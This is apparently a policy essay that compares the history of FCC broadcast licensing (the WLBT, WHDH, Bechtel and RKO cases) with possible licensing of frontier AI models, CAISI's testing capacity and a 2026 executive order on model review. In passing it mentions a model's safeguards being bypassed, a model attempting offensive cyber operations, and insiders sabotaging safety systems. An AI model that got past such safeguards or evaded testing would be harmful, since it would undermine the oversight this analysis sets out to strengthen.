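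Vagueness also makes capture harder to prove. Engstrom (2013) points out that showing policy has departed from the public interest requires first defining the public interest. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers could take that definition from the laws Congress has passed and ask whether an agency has favored industry over the law's intent. This works for a law that sets a pollution limit, but it helps little when the law tells the agency to serve the public interest. The same vagueness makes a false accusation of capture hard to refute.

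The cable rules were detailed, specifying which markets and programs they covered, but they still favored broadcasters. The court in *Home Box Office* also criticized the private meetings that commissioners and staff had held with interested companies while the FCC was writing the pay-cable limits. A company may try to influence each decision under a vague standard, whereas a detailed rule gives it reason to concentrate on the drafting. But drafting leaves a text and a record of evidence, and in 1977 the judges could see that the evidence was thin. Judges could not have learned of Mack's loans from the reasons the FCC gave for the Miami award.

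### Research on capture in AI policy

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists several features of AI that make capture likely: fast innovation, an industry that knows much more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few companies. Officials who know they lack expertise seek it from the dominant companies, which have a stake in the advice they give. In the federal reviews of 2026, large developers were allowed to see a framework that the government kept secret from others.

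AI companies might try to capture an AI agency, and so might the industries they compete with. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. These groups could press the agency to hold back competing models, as broadcasters pressed the FCC to restrict cable television. A broad public-interest standard would help them, since almost any harm to an existing profession can count as harm to the public.

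The most direct study of the question so far is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what capture would look like in the United States and how companies might bring it about. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Stigler's theory suggests instead that large developers would seek strict rules to keep out competitors. Altman's record fits both concerns, since he proposed a license in 2023 and later opposed required approval.

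The researchers counted how many interviews mentioned each channel of influence:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or influencing which issues officials take up | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

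These numbers show which channels the experts noticed, not how well each one works. Lobbying is easier to notice than a research project that nobody funded, so the true order of effectiveness could be different. Seventeen people are also too few to represent everyone who works on AI policy. The study helps identify where to look, but it lacks the evidence required by Carpenter and Moss's second and third conditions, that a particular policy changed and that companies caused the change.

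Later work examines more specific channels of influence. Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies use "AI safety" as an argument against oversight. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies how public comments bring evidence to regulators. Unlike interviews, comments allow researchers to compare what a company asked for with what the agency then wrote. But even a close match wouldn't show whether the company had persuaded the agency or both had reached the same view independently. Comments also leave out private conversations, such as those between Whiteside and Mack.

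## Lawsuits and contested hearings over broadcast licenses

In the best-known cases of license loss, outsiders, either viewers or companies that wanted the frequency for themselves, pushed the FCC to act. To take part in a case or appeal the result, they needed standing, a legally recognized stake in the outcome. The FCC tried to limit who had standing, but the courts kept expanding the group.

### Rival applicants

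In 1940 the Supreme Court let stations appeal when a new competitor would cost them money, and in 1943 it extended that right to stations facing signal interference. The FCC had opposed the right to appeal in both cases. License applicants gained a stronger right in 1945, when the Court ruled in a dispute over one frequency in western Michigan that the FCC had to give both of two conflicting applicants a hearing before granting either a license.

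Fetzer Broadcasting applied in March 1944 to build a station in Grand Rapids on 1230 kilocycles. In May the Ashbacker Radio company asked to move its Muskegon station to the same frequency. The FCC expected "intolerable interference" if both used it, so it could grant only one application. In June it granted Fetzer's without a hearing and, on the same day, scheduled a hearing on Ashbacker's.

In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled that when two genuine applications cannot both be granted, the FCC may not grant one before hearing both. The FCC had already granted Fetzer's application, so Ashbacker could win only if the agency took back that grant. Justice William Douglas wrote that this made the right to a hearing "an empty thing". Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented, arguing that the FCC's job was to serve the public, not to protect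 applicants' private rights, and that the Court was imposing courtroom procedures Congress had not asked for.

Because the FCC had to judge renewals by the same considerations as new applications, the ruling also allowed a rival to demand a comparative hearing whenever a station's license expired.

### WLBT and its viewers

Viewers had no such right. They could write to the FCC, and people in Jackson, Mississippi, did so for years about the television station WLBT. Black people made up almost 45 percent of the population in its main service area. In 1955 the FCC received a complaint that WLBT had cut off a network program on race relations while the NAACP's general counsel was appearing, and had put up a sign reading "Sorry, Cable Trouble". Another complaint, in 1957, was that the station had aired a pro-segregation program and refused time to the other side. The FCC found that WLBT had violated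 the fairness doctrine, but called the violations isolated and renewed the license for three years.

More complaints followed the unrest at the University of Mississippi in 1962. When WLBT applied for renewal in March 1964, the Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ, a national Protestant denomination, petitioned the FCC to deny the renewal. A local congregation and two Mississippi civil rights leaders, Aaron Henry and Robert L. T. Smith, joined the petition. The petitioners had monitored a typical week of WLBT's programs. They alleged that Black people and institutions got much less airtime than others, that the programs were disrespectful to Black people, and that the station ran too many commercials.

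In May 1965 the FCC ruled that the petitioners lacked standing because they could show no greater injury than the general public. It still considered their claims and said it was "a close question" whether to hold a hearing. It renewed the license for one year, on condition that WLBT follow the fairness doctrine and "immediately cease discriminatory programming patterns". The commissioners reasoned that Jackson needed a well-run station at a critical time in race relations.

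The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision in March 1966. Judge Warren Burger, in *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966), pointed out that the FCC's approach let an electronics manufacturer contest a station's license because the station's owner also sold appliances, but did not let the station's viewers contest it. Viewers also could not rely on other stations to object, since broadcasters might have a "gentleman's agreement" to leave each other alone. The FCC feared that a "host of parties" would descend on it, but Burger expected the cost of taking part to limit how many did, and he let the FCC restrict participation to responsible representatives of the community. He was largely right, since petitions and objections remained rare in the 1970s compared with renewal applications.

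The FCC also argued that it had not needed a hearing because it had accepted the petitioners' allegations. Burger replied that the law barred the FCC from renewing the license of a station with such a history. He wrote that the FCC had "elected to post the Wolf to guard the Sheep". WLBT denied the charges, so it had not even promised to reform.

At the hearing that followed, the FCC's examiner expected the petitioners to prove their charges, although the law required WLBT to show that it deserved renewal. He called their monitoring study "worthless". One viewer testified that the picture had disappeared just as a program showed the Woolworth's lunch counter in Jackson where Black demonstrators had held a sit-in. The viewer had telephoned WLBT, and a man there had confirmed that the station cut the program off because of that scene. The examiner struck the man's answer from the record as hearsay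 and later found "not one iota of evidence" for the allegation. In 1968 the FCC adopted most of his findings and gave WLBT a full three-year license, over the dissents of Commissioners Cox and Johnson.

In his second *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* opinion (1969), Burger wrote that the FCC had shown a "curious neutrality-in-favor-of-the-licensee" and that its conduct in the case was "beyond repair". The court vacated WLBT's license and told the FCC to invite new applications for the channel rather than hold another hearing on the renewal. WLBT's owner could apply too, and the FCC could let it run the station in the meantime.

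The FCC objected that section 307(d) of the Communications Act kept a license in force until the agency made a final decision on its renewal. Two of the judges doubted that Congress had meant to let a station keep its license indefinitely "merely because the Commission proves unable or unwilling" to hold a proceeding that would stand up in court.

Fourteen years after the first complaint, the judges vacated WLBT's license because the FCC had mishandled the hearing. They never decided whether the station had discriminated. But the petitioners had accomplished much more than nine years of letters had. Burger thought that without the petitioners, the FCC might well have renewed the license routinely in 1964.

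### WHDH and the weight of a good record

In comparative hearings, the FCC had to rank applicants who might all be acceptable. In 1965 it issued a policy statement that aimed to spread control of the media among many owners and to secure the "best practicable service". It tried to predict service from factors such as whether the owners would work at the station, their past broadcasting record, their proposed programs and how efficiently they would use the frequency. But it had no common unit for comparing a good record with a local owner.

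WHDH, a radio station owned by the Boston Herald-Traveler newspaper company, applied for a television license in 1947 and won Boston's Channel 5 in April 1957, according to Judge Danaher's opinion in *Massachusetts Bay Telecasters, Inc*. It then emerged that Robert Choate of WHDH had made improper private contacts with the FCC during the case. In 1962 the FCC confirmed the award but gave WHDH a license for only four months. Other companies applied for the channel when that license came up for renewal.

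In 1966 the hearing examiner, Herbert Sharfman, recommended renewing WHDH's license. He wrote that on the FCC's traditional criteria, WHDH "should have cashed in its chips and gone home before the game started", because few of its owners worked at the station and its rivals had more local owners. But he gave more weight to WHDH's favorable broadcasting record than to its rivals' promises, following a 1951 decision in which the FCC had preferred a station's established service to a newcomer's plans.

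In January 1969 the commissioners accepted most of Sharfman's factual findings but gave the channel to a rival, Boston Broadcasters. Under the decision, *In the Matter of WHDH, Inc* (1969), a past record mattered only if it was unusually good or bad. The commissioners said Sharfman's approach would put an "extraordinary and improper burden" on new applicants.

Both positions were defensible. Always renewing the license of an owner with a satisfactory record would make competition at renewal largely a formality, but ignoring that record would discard the agency's best evidence of how the owner will behave. The statute contained no rule for choosing between the two positions, so the same findings could support either result.

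The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in November 1970 in *Greater Boston Television Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1970), and the Supreme Court declined to review it the following June. WHDH's authority to operate ended on March 19, 1972, nearly 15 years after it had won the channel.

### Bechtel and the missing evidence

The FCC later tried to make its comparisons more objective by using numbers. It gave the most weight to "integration", the promise that a station's owners would also manage it, and scored each owner-manager with this formula:

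Score = 10,000 × ownership share × (weekly hours ÷ 40)²

A sole owner who promised to work 40 hours a week scored 10,000 points, and one who promised 36 hours scored 8,100. A lead of 1,250 points was "clear", so local ties and broadcasting experience could not overcome it. A newcomer who knew nothing about the town or broadcasting could therefore promise four more hours a week and beat a veteran broadcaster who had lived there all his life.

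Susan Bechtel was the only one of four applicants for an FM station in Selbyville, Delaware, who would not promise to combine ownership and management. An FCC judge chose another applicant in 1989, although Bechtel's station would have reached 21 percent more people. The commission at first refused to consider her argument that its preference for applicants who promised this made no sense. The appeals court ordered it to do so in 1992.

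After the FCC defended the policy, the court struck it down in *Bechtel v. Federal Communications Commission* (1993). The FCC had predicted that owner-managers would take more interest in their stations, know more about local needs and obey the rules more carefully. Judge Stephen Williams found that in 28 years the agency had gathered no evidence that integration produced any of these benefits. Courts usually defer to an agency's predictions, but Williams held that the agency must also find out whether they come true.

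The FCC could not tell from its own files how long winners kept their promises to manage their stations. Winners had to report changes only once, a year after the station began program tests, and could then sell it to a buyer who had no intention of managing it. When Bechtel challenged the FCC to name one winner who had kept such a promise for an appreciable time, it named none.

Applicants had meanwhile learned what to tell the FCC. In the Selbyville case, wealthy retirees promised to move to small Delaware towns where they had no connections, and friends who owned a station together swore not to consult each other. In another case, a partner received full credit for a 10 percent stake that had cost him $10. The FCC also had no data to justify squaring the hours in its formula instead of cubing them, despite the formula's apparent precision.

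Williams warned that even if the FCC found traits that successful broadcasters shared, applicants would imitate them to win licenses, and the traits would stop predicting success. The same could happen with any measure of an AI company's commitment to safety if the company can satisfy it when applying and stop after approval.

### RKO General's two decades in litigation

RKO General, a subsidiary of General Tire, owned the television stations KHJ-TV in Los Angeles, WNAC-TV in Boston and WOR-TV in New York. In 1965 a group of investors called Fidelity Television applied for KHJ-TV's license. Other companies challenged WNAC-TV's license in 1969. The FCC later made the Los Angeles and New York renewals depend on the outcome in Boston.

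The original dispute was partly about reciprocal trading, in which companies advertised on RKO's stations in return for business from RKO or its parent, General Tire. An FCC judge recommended renewing the Boston license in 1974. In December 1975 one of the rivals asked the FCC to reopen the case because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating General Tire for bribery and secret accounts. RKO answered that the charges had "no factual or legal foundation." General Tire admitted much of the misconduct in a report released in July 1977.

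In June 1980 the FCC refused to renew any of the three licenses. The appeals court rejected most of the FCC's reasoning in *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1981). Judge Abner Mikva held that the FCC could not disqualify RKO for reciprocal deals made in the early 1960s, when such deals were not clearly improper. The FCC had also accused RKO of knowingly filing false financial reports, but it had not held a hearing on what RKO knew. General Tire's misconduct outside broadcasting weighed against RKO but was not enough by itself to disqualify the company, as the FCC had conceded.

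The court sent the Los Angeles and New York cases back to the FCC but upheld the Boston decision, because RKO had not been candid with the agency. A written rule required applicants to report significant changes within 30 days, and RKO had not reported the SEC's investigation. Like many owners before it, RKO had lost a license for breaking a specific duty.

In April 1982, the Supreme Court let stand the ruling that took away RKO's license for its Boston television station (The Christian Science Monitor, *Court lets license removal stand at Boston TV outlet*, 1982). RKO sold the station's physical assets that year for $24 million. By 1986, RKO's New York station was based in Secaucus, New Jersey, and RKO planned to sell it.

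RKO's other stations were also at risk. In August 1987, FCC judge Edward Kuhlmann ruled against KHJ-TV, another television station and 12 radio stations. He wrote that no earlier FCC case involved "dishonesty comparable to RKO's". Time's *Turning Off RKO's Licenses* estimated that RKO's assets, worth $750 million or more, could lose 90 percent of their value. RKO appealed to the commissioners in October, arguing that Kuhlmann had made factual and legal errors and that RKO itself had reported some of the overbilling he condemned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *RKO Appeals Revocation of Its Broadcast Licenses* (1987).

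The commissioners approved a settlement in July 1988 instead of taking the licenses, partly because the case had gone on so long. Commissioner James Quello, in *Statement on Settlement Agreement of RKO Broadcast Properties* (1988), called the result "quite reasonable given the complexity and the longevity of the proceedings".

| Station | Contest began | How it ended | Approximate years |
|---|---|---|---|
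| WLBT, Jackson | 1964 | Court vacated the license, 1969 | 5 |
| WHDH-TV, Boston | 1957 | Authority to operate ended, 1972 | 15 |
| WNAC-TV, Boston | 1969 | Supreme Court declined to hear RKO's appeal, 1982 | 13 |
| KHJ-TV, Los Angeles | 1965 | FCC approved a settlement, 1988 | 23 |

### Challengers who could be paid to leave

Anyone who could tie up a valuable license could ask for money to end the dispute. In November 1985, RKO and Fidelity agreed to sell KHJ-TV to Westinghouse. RKO would withdraw its renewal application, and Fidelity would receive the license and immediately transfer it to Westinghouse. RKO would get $212 million, and Fidelity's 52 shareholders would share $95 million, or about $1.8 million each, for a station they had never run. Judge Kuhlmann refused to approve the deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Rejects RKO Deal to Sell KHJ-TV*. The FCC had barred RKO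 from selling the station until it decided whether RKO was fit to hold a license, and he thought the deal was a way around that ban.

Contested hearings were so expensive that even a station certain to win could have reason to pay a challenger to withdraw. Suppose a hearing would cost a station $1 million and the challenger would withdraw for $600,000. The station would save $400,000 by paying, and the challenger would profit if it had spent less than $600,000 on the case, but the public would not learn whether the station deserved renewal.

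Limits on settlement payments could remove the profit from challenging a license, but not every other motive for doing so. In June 1994 Adams Communications applied for the channel of WTVE, a television station in Reading, Pennsylvania, that carried home shopping. None of Adams's 11 principals lived in the state. The FCC asked whether Adams meant to run a station or hoped to use the litigation and a settlement to establish that home shopping did not serve the public interest. FCC judge Richard Sippel issued his initial decision, *In the Matter of Reading Broadcasting, Inc* (2001), almost seven years after Adams applied. Congress had ended comparative renewals in 1996, but this case began under the old law.

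### Delay or enforcement

Critics of litigation can argue from these cases that it took years, enriched lawyers and gave investors a chance to be paid for filing an application. Defenders can respond that outsiders and judges made the FCC confront misconduct it would otherwise have tolerated.

WLBT is the defenders' strongest example. The FCC knew about the complaints and had found violations, but still renewed the license. The petitioners had no prospect of winning the channel, and they monitored the station for a week, which the FCC said it lacked the resources to do.

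The WHDH case is much weaker support. Choate's private contacts deserved a penalty, but the commissioners gave the channel to Boston Broadcasters after a general comparison of the applicants. WHDH's broadcasting record was favorable, and nothing in the decision shows that the station had served Boston viewers badly.

The RKO case is evidence for both sides. RKO's rivals wanted its licenses, and Fidelity's shareholders stood to make a fortune without ever running a station. But detectives hired by rivals discovered General Tire's secret funds, according to Time, and a rival told the FCC about the SEC investigation when RKO would not. A church or a viewers' group could hardly have paid for a case that lasted two decades.

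The evidence therefore supports letting affected members of the public take part in a licensing case more clearly than it supports letting competitors bid for the license. Congress made roughly this distinction in 1996, when it ended comparative renewals but kept petitions to deny. The change reduced opportunism, but it also removed the challengers with the most money and the strongest reason to investigate.

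### What any licensing law must decide about lawsuits

A law that licenses AI models would have to specify who may contest a license. Two models can be on the market at once, so the reasoning in *Ashbacker* would not entitle rival developers to a comparative hearing. A rival might still claim economic injury and would benefit from any delay. Independent researchers and people exposed to a model's risks are in a position more like that of WLBT's viewers, but they have no license to win, so someone else would have to pay their costs of contesting one.

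The law must also settle what evidence challengers can use. Anyone with a television could monitor WLBT, but outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer or the government gives them access. Without access, they would depend on the developer's filings, so a duty to report new test results promptly would matter as much as RKO's duty of candor did.

Legal delays matter more for AI than they did for television. KHJ-TV was still a valuable station after its 23-year license dispute, whereas a developer may replace a model within a year. If a court takes five years to decide whether an agency should have approved a model, the model will usually be out of use by then. Early court orders can help, as ABC's injunction did, but they leave the main dispute undecided.

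Finally, the law must specify whether the activity can continue during the case. RKO profited from delay because its stations stayed on the air, but delay hurts an applicant that cannot start until the case ends. A developer waiting to release a model would be in the same position as that applicant, and a challenger could demand money to withdraw. Letting the release go ahead would remove that leverage. The risk is reasonable if the model runs only on the company's own servers, because the company can shut it off if it loses. If the developer has published the weights, a successful challenge would achieve very little because the copies cannot be recalled.

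## What makes a license threat change an AI developer's behavior

An agency that can delay a model's release can cost its developer money without revoking a license. Whether this makes the developer more careful depends on how much being careful reduces the risk of delay.

### Weighing a safety measure against a threat

Suppose a developer is considering a safety measure, such as stronger safeguards to stop a model from helping hackers. If the company cares only about money, it will pay for the measure when

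Δp × L > C

Here C is the cost of the measure, L is what the developer would lose if the agency imposed its sanction, and Δp is how much the measure lowers the chance of the sanction. If the chance of a delay is 60 percent without the safeguards and 10 percent with them, Δp is 50 percentage points.

C is the cost of a safety measure minus what the measure saves the developer. Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that AI companies have a strong interest in avoiding headlines that link cyberattacks to a model that bypassed federal testing. If a measure costs $300 million but prevents $100 million in lost business, C is $200 million. If it saves more than it costs, the developer will adopt it anyway, so the license threat doesn't change that decision.

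The table below applies the test to a measure with a net cost of $200 million. All the numbers are invented.

| Threat | L | Δp | Δp × L | Does the developer take the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation, which the agency almost never uses | $50 billion | 0.1% | $50 million | No |
| A 30-day delay, which it uses often | $600 million | 50% | $300 million | Yes |
| Revocation that depends on political favor | $50 billion | 0% | $0 | No |

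In the first case the developer skips the measure, even though revocation would cost it more than 80 times as much as the delay. Large penalties can still be useful. With $50 billion at stake, the measure would be worth taking if it lowered the chance of revocation by just over 0.4 percentage points, while the threat of delay works only if the measure lowers the chance of delay by more than 33 points. But developers may not believe the risk of revocation is even as high as 0.4%.

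In the third case, the agency decides whose license to revoke based only on who has offended the president, so a careful company is as likely to lose its license as a careless one. Safeguards won't protect a company, however much it fears revocation, so it will look for something that will. If praising the president lowered the chance of revocation by one percentage point, the praise would be worth $500 million to the company.

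In 2026, the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company found a way around the model's safeguards, but it did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar capabilities. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) asks whether officials were predisposed to punish Anthropic after its falling-out with the Pentagon. Two models are too few to settle that, and the warning that prompted the restriction concerned only Fable 5. But if developers can't tell why the government restricted one model and not the other, they don't know which safety measures would protect their own models from restriction.

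A safety measure can even raise the chance of a sanction, which makes Δp negative. If a company tests whether its model can help design a pathogen and finds that it can, the agency may hold up the release, while a competitor that ran no tests has nothing to report. The agency therefore gives companies a reason not to test, unless it can find such abilities itself or penalizes companies for not looking.

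The formula is a simplification. Companies have to guess Δp, and their executives may want to prevent harm for its own sake. They may also fear ruin so much that they would pay well over $50 million to remove a 0.1 percent risk of losing $50 billion. That fear could make the threat work in the first case but not in the third, where the measure removes no risk.

### Why agencies hesitate to use their largest threats

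To impose a sanction, an agency has to discover a lapse and decide to act on it. Suppose it discovers half of all lapses. If it always delays the release when it discovers one, a measure that prevents the lapse has a Δp of 50 percent. If it revokes the license in one of every 500 cases it discovers, Δp is 0.1 percent. The first two rows of the table could therefore describe the same agency, discovering lapses at the same rate.

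An agency might hesitate to revoke a license because revocation also hurts people who did nothing wrong, including businesses that build products on popular models and government offices that use them. When the FCC took Channel 5 away from WHDH, it gave the channel to another company, and Boston viewers kept a station. An AI agency could not hand a company's model to a competitor in the same way, so customers would have to switch to a different model and check that their products still worked.

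After the Commerce Department blocked access to Anthropic's models in 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pressed the department to work with the company on restoring access, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Other developers could reasonably conclude that a ban on a popular model would not last.

A delay before release is easier to carry out because few customers depend on the model yet. But it can also keep the model from people who defend computer systems, who may need it to find weaknesses before attackers do. IFP, a think tank, reported in May 2026 that the federal agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release. Sexton would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a new model before everyone else, which would make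 a delay less harmful and so easier for an agency to keep in place.

### How frontier models differ from broadcast stations

Developers of frontier models have a great deal to lose without a license, even though the models aren't scarce the way frequencies are. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and a company that cannot sell the system may never earn that back.

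Spectrum scarcity helps a regulator catch unlicensed broadcasters. A pirate station interferes with licensed ones, which gives them a reason to complain, and the FCC can trace its signal with specially equipped vehicles, as Brookings describes. Someone who runs a copied AI model on a private computer doesn't interfere with anyone or emit a signal that a regulator could trace.

The small number of frontier AI developers makes lapses easier to find but revocation harder to carry out. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number in the United States at five to ten. An AI agency could assign several people to each developer, whereas the FCC in the late 1970s had about one staff position for every 23 stations and could not watch many of them closely. But closing one of 9,000 stations barely affected broadcasting as a whole, while shutting out one of five AI developers would leave customers with four companies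 to choose from.

The pace of AI development makes delay a stronger threat than it was in broadcasting. Thirty days is about 1 percent of an eight-year broadcast license, but if a developer replaces a model after six months, a 30-day delay can take away a sixth of the model's time on the market. Renewal would be nearly useless as a check, because a developer that released a model every six months would release 16 during one eight-year license. The agency would have to review each major release or supervise the company continuously.

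Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer rules that apply to large developers rather than to individual models, partly because a rule for models needs a threshold. The threshold is usually the amount of computing power used in training, which can be a poor guide to what a model can do. They cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in a California bill of that year. A developer below the threshold faces no sanction, so L is zero however dangerous its model is. A threshold would also give companies a reason to count their computing power in whatever way kept them below it.

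The relevant conduct is also harder to observe than a broadcast. AI developers learn what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse can prepare, according to Ball and Frazier. Many models also do better with more computing time per question, so testers with little computing power may miss an ability that a well-funded attacker would find. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* adds that some risks surface only once companies and government agencies are using a model.

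An AI model can be dangerous before its release, whereas a station can mislead its listeners only by broadcasting. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that any dangerous properties would probably arise during training. They also worry about insiders who sabotage a developer's safety systems, and note that developers are trying to automate much of their own AI research. A deployment license gives the agency no control over any of this unless "deployment" includes use by the company's own staff. A developer that has to postpone a public release might even use the model more intensively internally in the meantime.

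Once a developer has published a model's weights, revoking permission for that model barely hurts the developer and protects few people. The agency can still fine the company or delay its next release. These penalties are a serious threat to a company with more models on the way, but hardly threaten one that has little money and plans no more releases.

American developers also have foreign competitors, some of which publish their weights. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited estimates that Chinese models might be only three to six months behind leading American ones. He also quoted British and American testers who found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

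Foreign competition makes a delay more damaging to a developer, because customers can go elsewhere. It also makes officials less willing to impose a delay and limits what a long one can achieve. If a comparable foreign model will appear in three months, a 30-day delay can still give defenders time to repair their software, but a year-long ban would mostly keep the American version off the market. The American lead of three to six months is an overall estimate, though, and the lead in a particular skill, such as designing pathogens, may be longer. An agency would need to know the lead in the specific dangerous skill before deciding how long to delay a release.

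### How much CAISI can find out

The main US office for testing frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Companies take part voluntarily, and CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and others to evaluate unreleased models.

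The center had about $15 million for fiscal 2026. According to IFP, $10 million came from Congress and the rest was about half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives only the $10 million and puts it at about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Transformer counts the loan and writes that the British institute has almost six times the center's funding. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

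| Budget | Dollars per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI in fiscal 2026, including the loan | about 15 million |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House | 20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal CAISI | 26 million |
| NIST's request for CAISI for fiscal 2027 | 28 million |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped CAISI | 84 million |
| Draft Great American AI Act | 100 million |

The 2027 request in NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) would pay for little more than IFP's minimal version, which would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards but have limited ability to work with industry. IFP calculates that spending the same fraction of the national budget as Britain would cost the United States $850 million a year. That figure is less useful than the $84 million, because testing a model doesn't cost ten times more in a country with a larger government.

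CAISI probably has a few dozen employees. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes the center's six teams only as "small", and none was hiring at the end of September 2026. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so CAISI's $15 million budget would pay for at most about 43 people, with nothing left for computing. According to Transformer, UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, and UK AISI reports more than 100 technical employees.

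More money alone would not solve the hiring problem. Most federal salaries stop at $195,200, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000, according to America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Recruits from the industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. CAISI has still attracted some well-regarded researchers, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI.

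An agency's capacity affects Δp. In the invented example of the 30-day delay, the agency discovered half of all lapses. If it had the staff to discover only a quarter, the measure would be worth $150 million to the developer, which is less than it costs, so the developer would skip it. The agency could make up for this by doubling the delay to 60 days, but longer delays hurt more customers and do more damage when the agency has made a mistake.

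Outsiders can't easily judge how much CAISI discovers now. Transformer noticed that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities that the British institute found but none from CAISI. CAISI may have passed its findings on privately. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, although NIST posted a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July. No federal official or AI company has a legal duty to act on what CAISI finds. A developer that ignores CAISI today risks bad publicity and the anger of officials, but it has no license that the government could revoke.

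### Conditions that outsiders can check

For a license threat to lead to a safety measure, an agency must be able to get access to the model in time, recognize a lapse and impose a sanction for it. The chances of these steps multiply. If each succeeds half the time when the earlier ones have, skipping the measure raises the chance of a sanction (Δp) by at most 12.5 percentage points. The threat of a $600 million delay then adds at most $75 million to the expected cost of skipping the measure, so the developer still skips a $200 million measure.

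The agency needs the model early enough for its findings to affect the release. Ball and Frazier suggest that companies might accept testing two or three weeks before launch. That may be long enough to warn defenders, but retraining a model would probably take longer. Outsiders could check the timing if the agency published the date it received each model alongside the release date. For dangers inside the company, the relevant date is when employees start using the model in their work, which can be much earlier than the release.

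Early access is of little use unless the agency can tell careful developers from careless ones. If it relies on what companies report, it rewards those that report little. An independent laboratory could measure the agency's skill by planting known weaknesses in several models and counting how many the agency's testers find. Some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, don't show in a model's answers. The agency would have to verify those by inspecting the company, and it would have to publish how often it did so.

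The agency also needs penalties it is willing to use, from fines and short delays up to revocation. Sexton wants any decision to block a model to be time-limited and as reversible as possible, and officials will find such a decision easier to make. The best evidence that the penalties are credible would be a record of small ones against several companies, including some on good terms with the government. Without such a record, developers have to guess whether the agency would ever impose a large one.

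Developers must be able to connect each penalty to a safety failure. According to Sexton, the government did not explain why it lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 or what had changed to make the model safe. Other developers therefore learned little about how to avoid the same restrictions. An agency could publish the finding behind each penalty and the change that ended it, leaving out details that would help attackers. Researchers could then check whether models with similar test results received similar treatment.

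None of this will matter if developers expect political officials to make the final decision on other grounds. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor resigned in July, and by November staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to ABC News. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the administration also planned to move three senior officials from CAISI to the White House.

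Placing the center closer to the president would give developers more reason to lobby the president's aides instead of satisfying the testers, though some people think it could also bring the center more attention and money, both of which it could use. Congress could give the director a fixed term and require the agency to publish its recommendations even when officials overrule them. Anyone could then count how often the final decision departed from the testers' advice, and for which companies. But formal independence would not be enough. The FCC, which Congress created as an independent commission, still ordered the early review of ABC's licenses one day after the president demanded that the network fire Kimmel.

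## The US government's 2026 review of frontier models

In June 2026 federal officials began to influence when the public could use particular AI models and who could use them first. Congress had passed no licensing law, and the officials published few of the rules they applied. Their reviews are the closest thing so far to a trial of broad government discretion over AI releases. The reviews followed Anthropic's April announcement that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the think tank Center for American Progress.

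### What the executive order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The benchmark is a secret process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on AI developers for money, check the assessments.

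Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Their early access is partly meant to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, secure their systems.

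The order sets no limit on the time before public release, although news reports described a 30-day review. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days run until the trusted partners get the model, and that the order doesn't specify how long they may have it before the public does. If a developer gave the government a model on June 1 and the partners received it on July 1, the public might get it in July, the next year or never.

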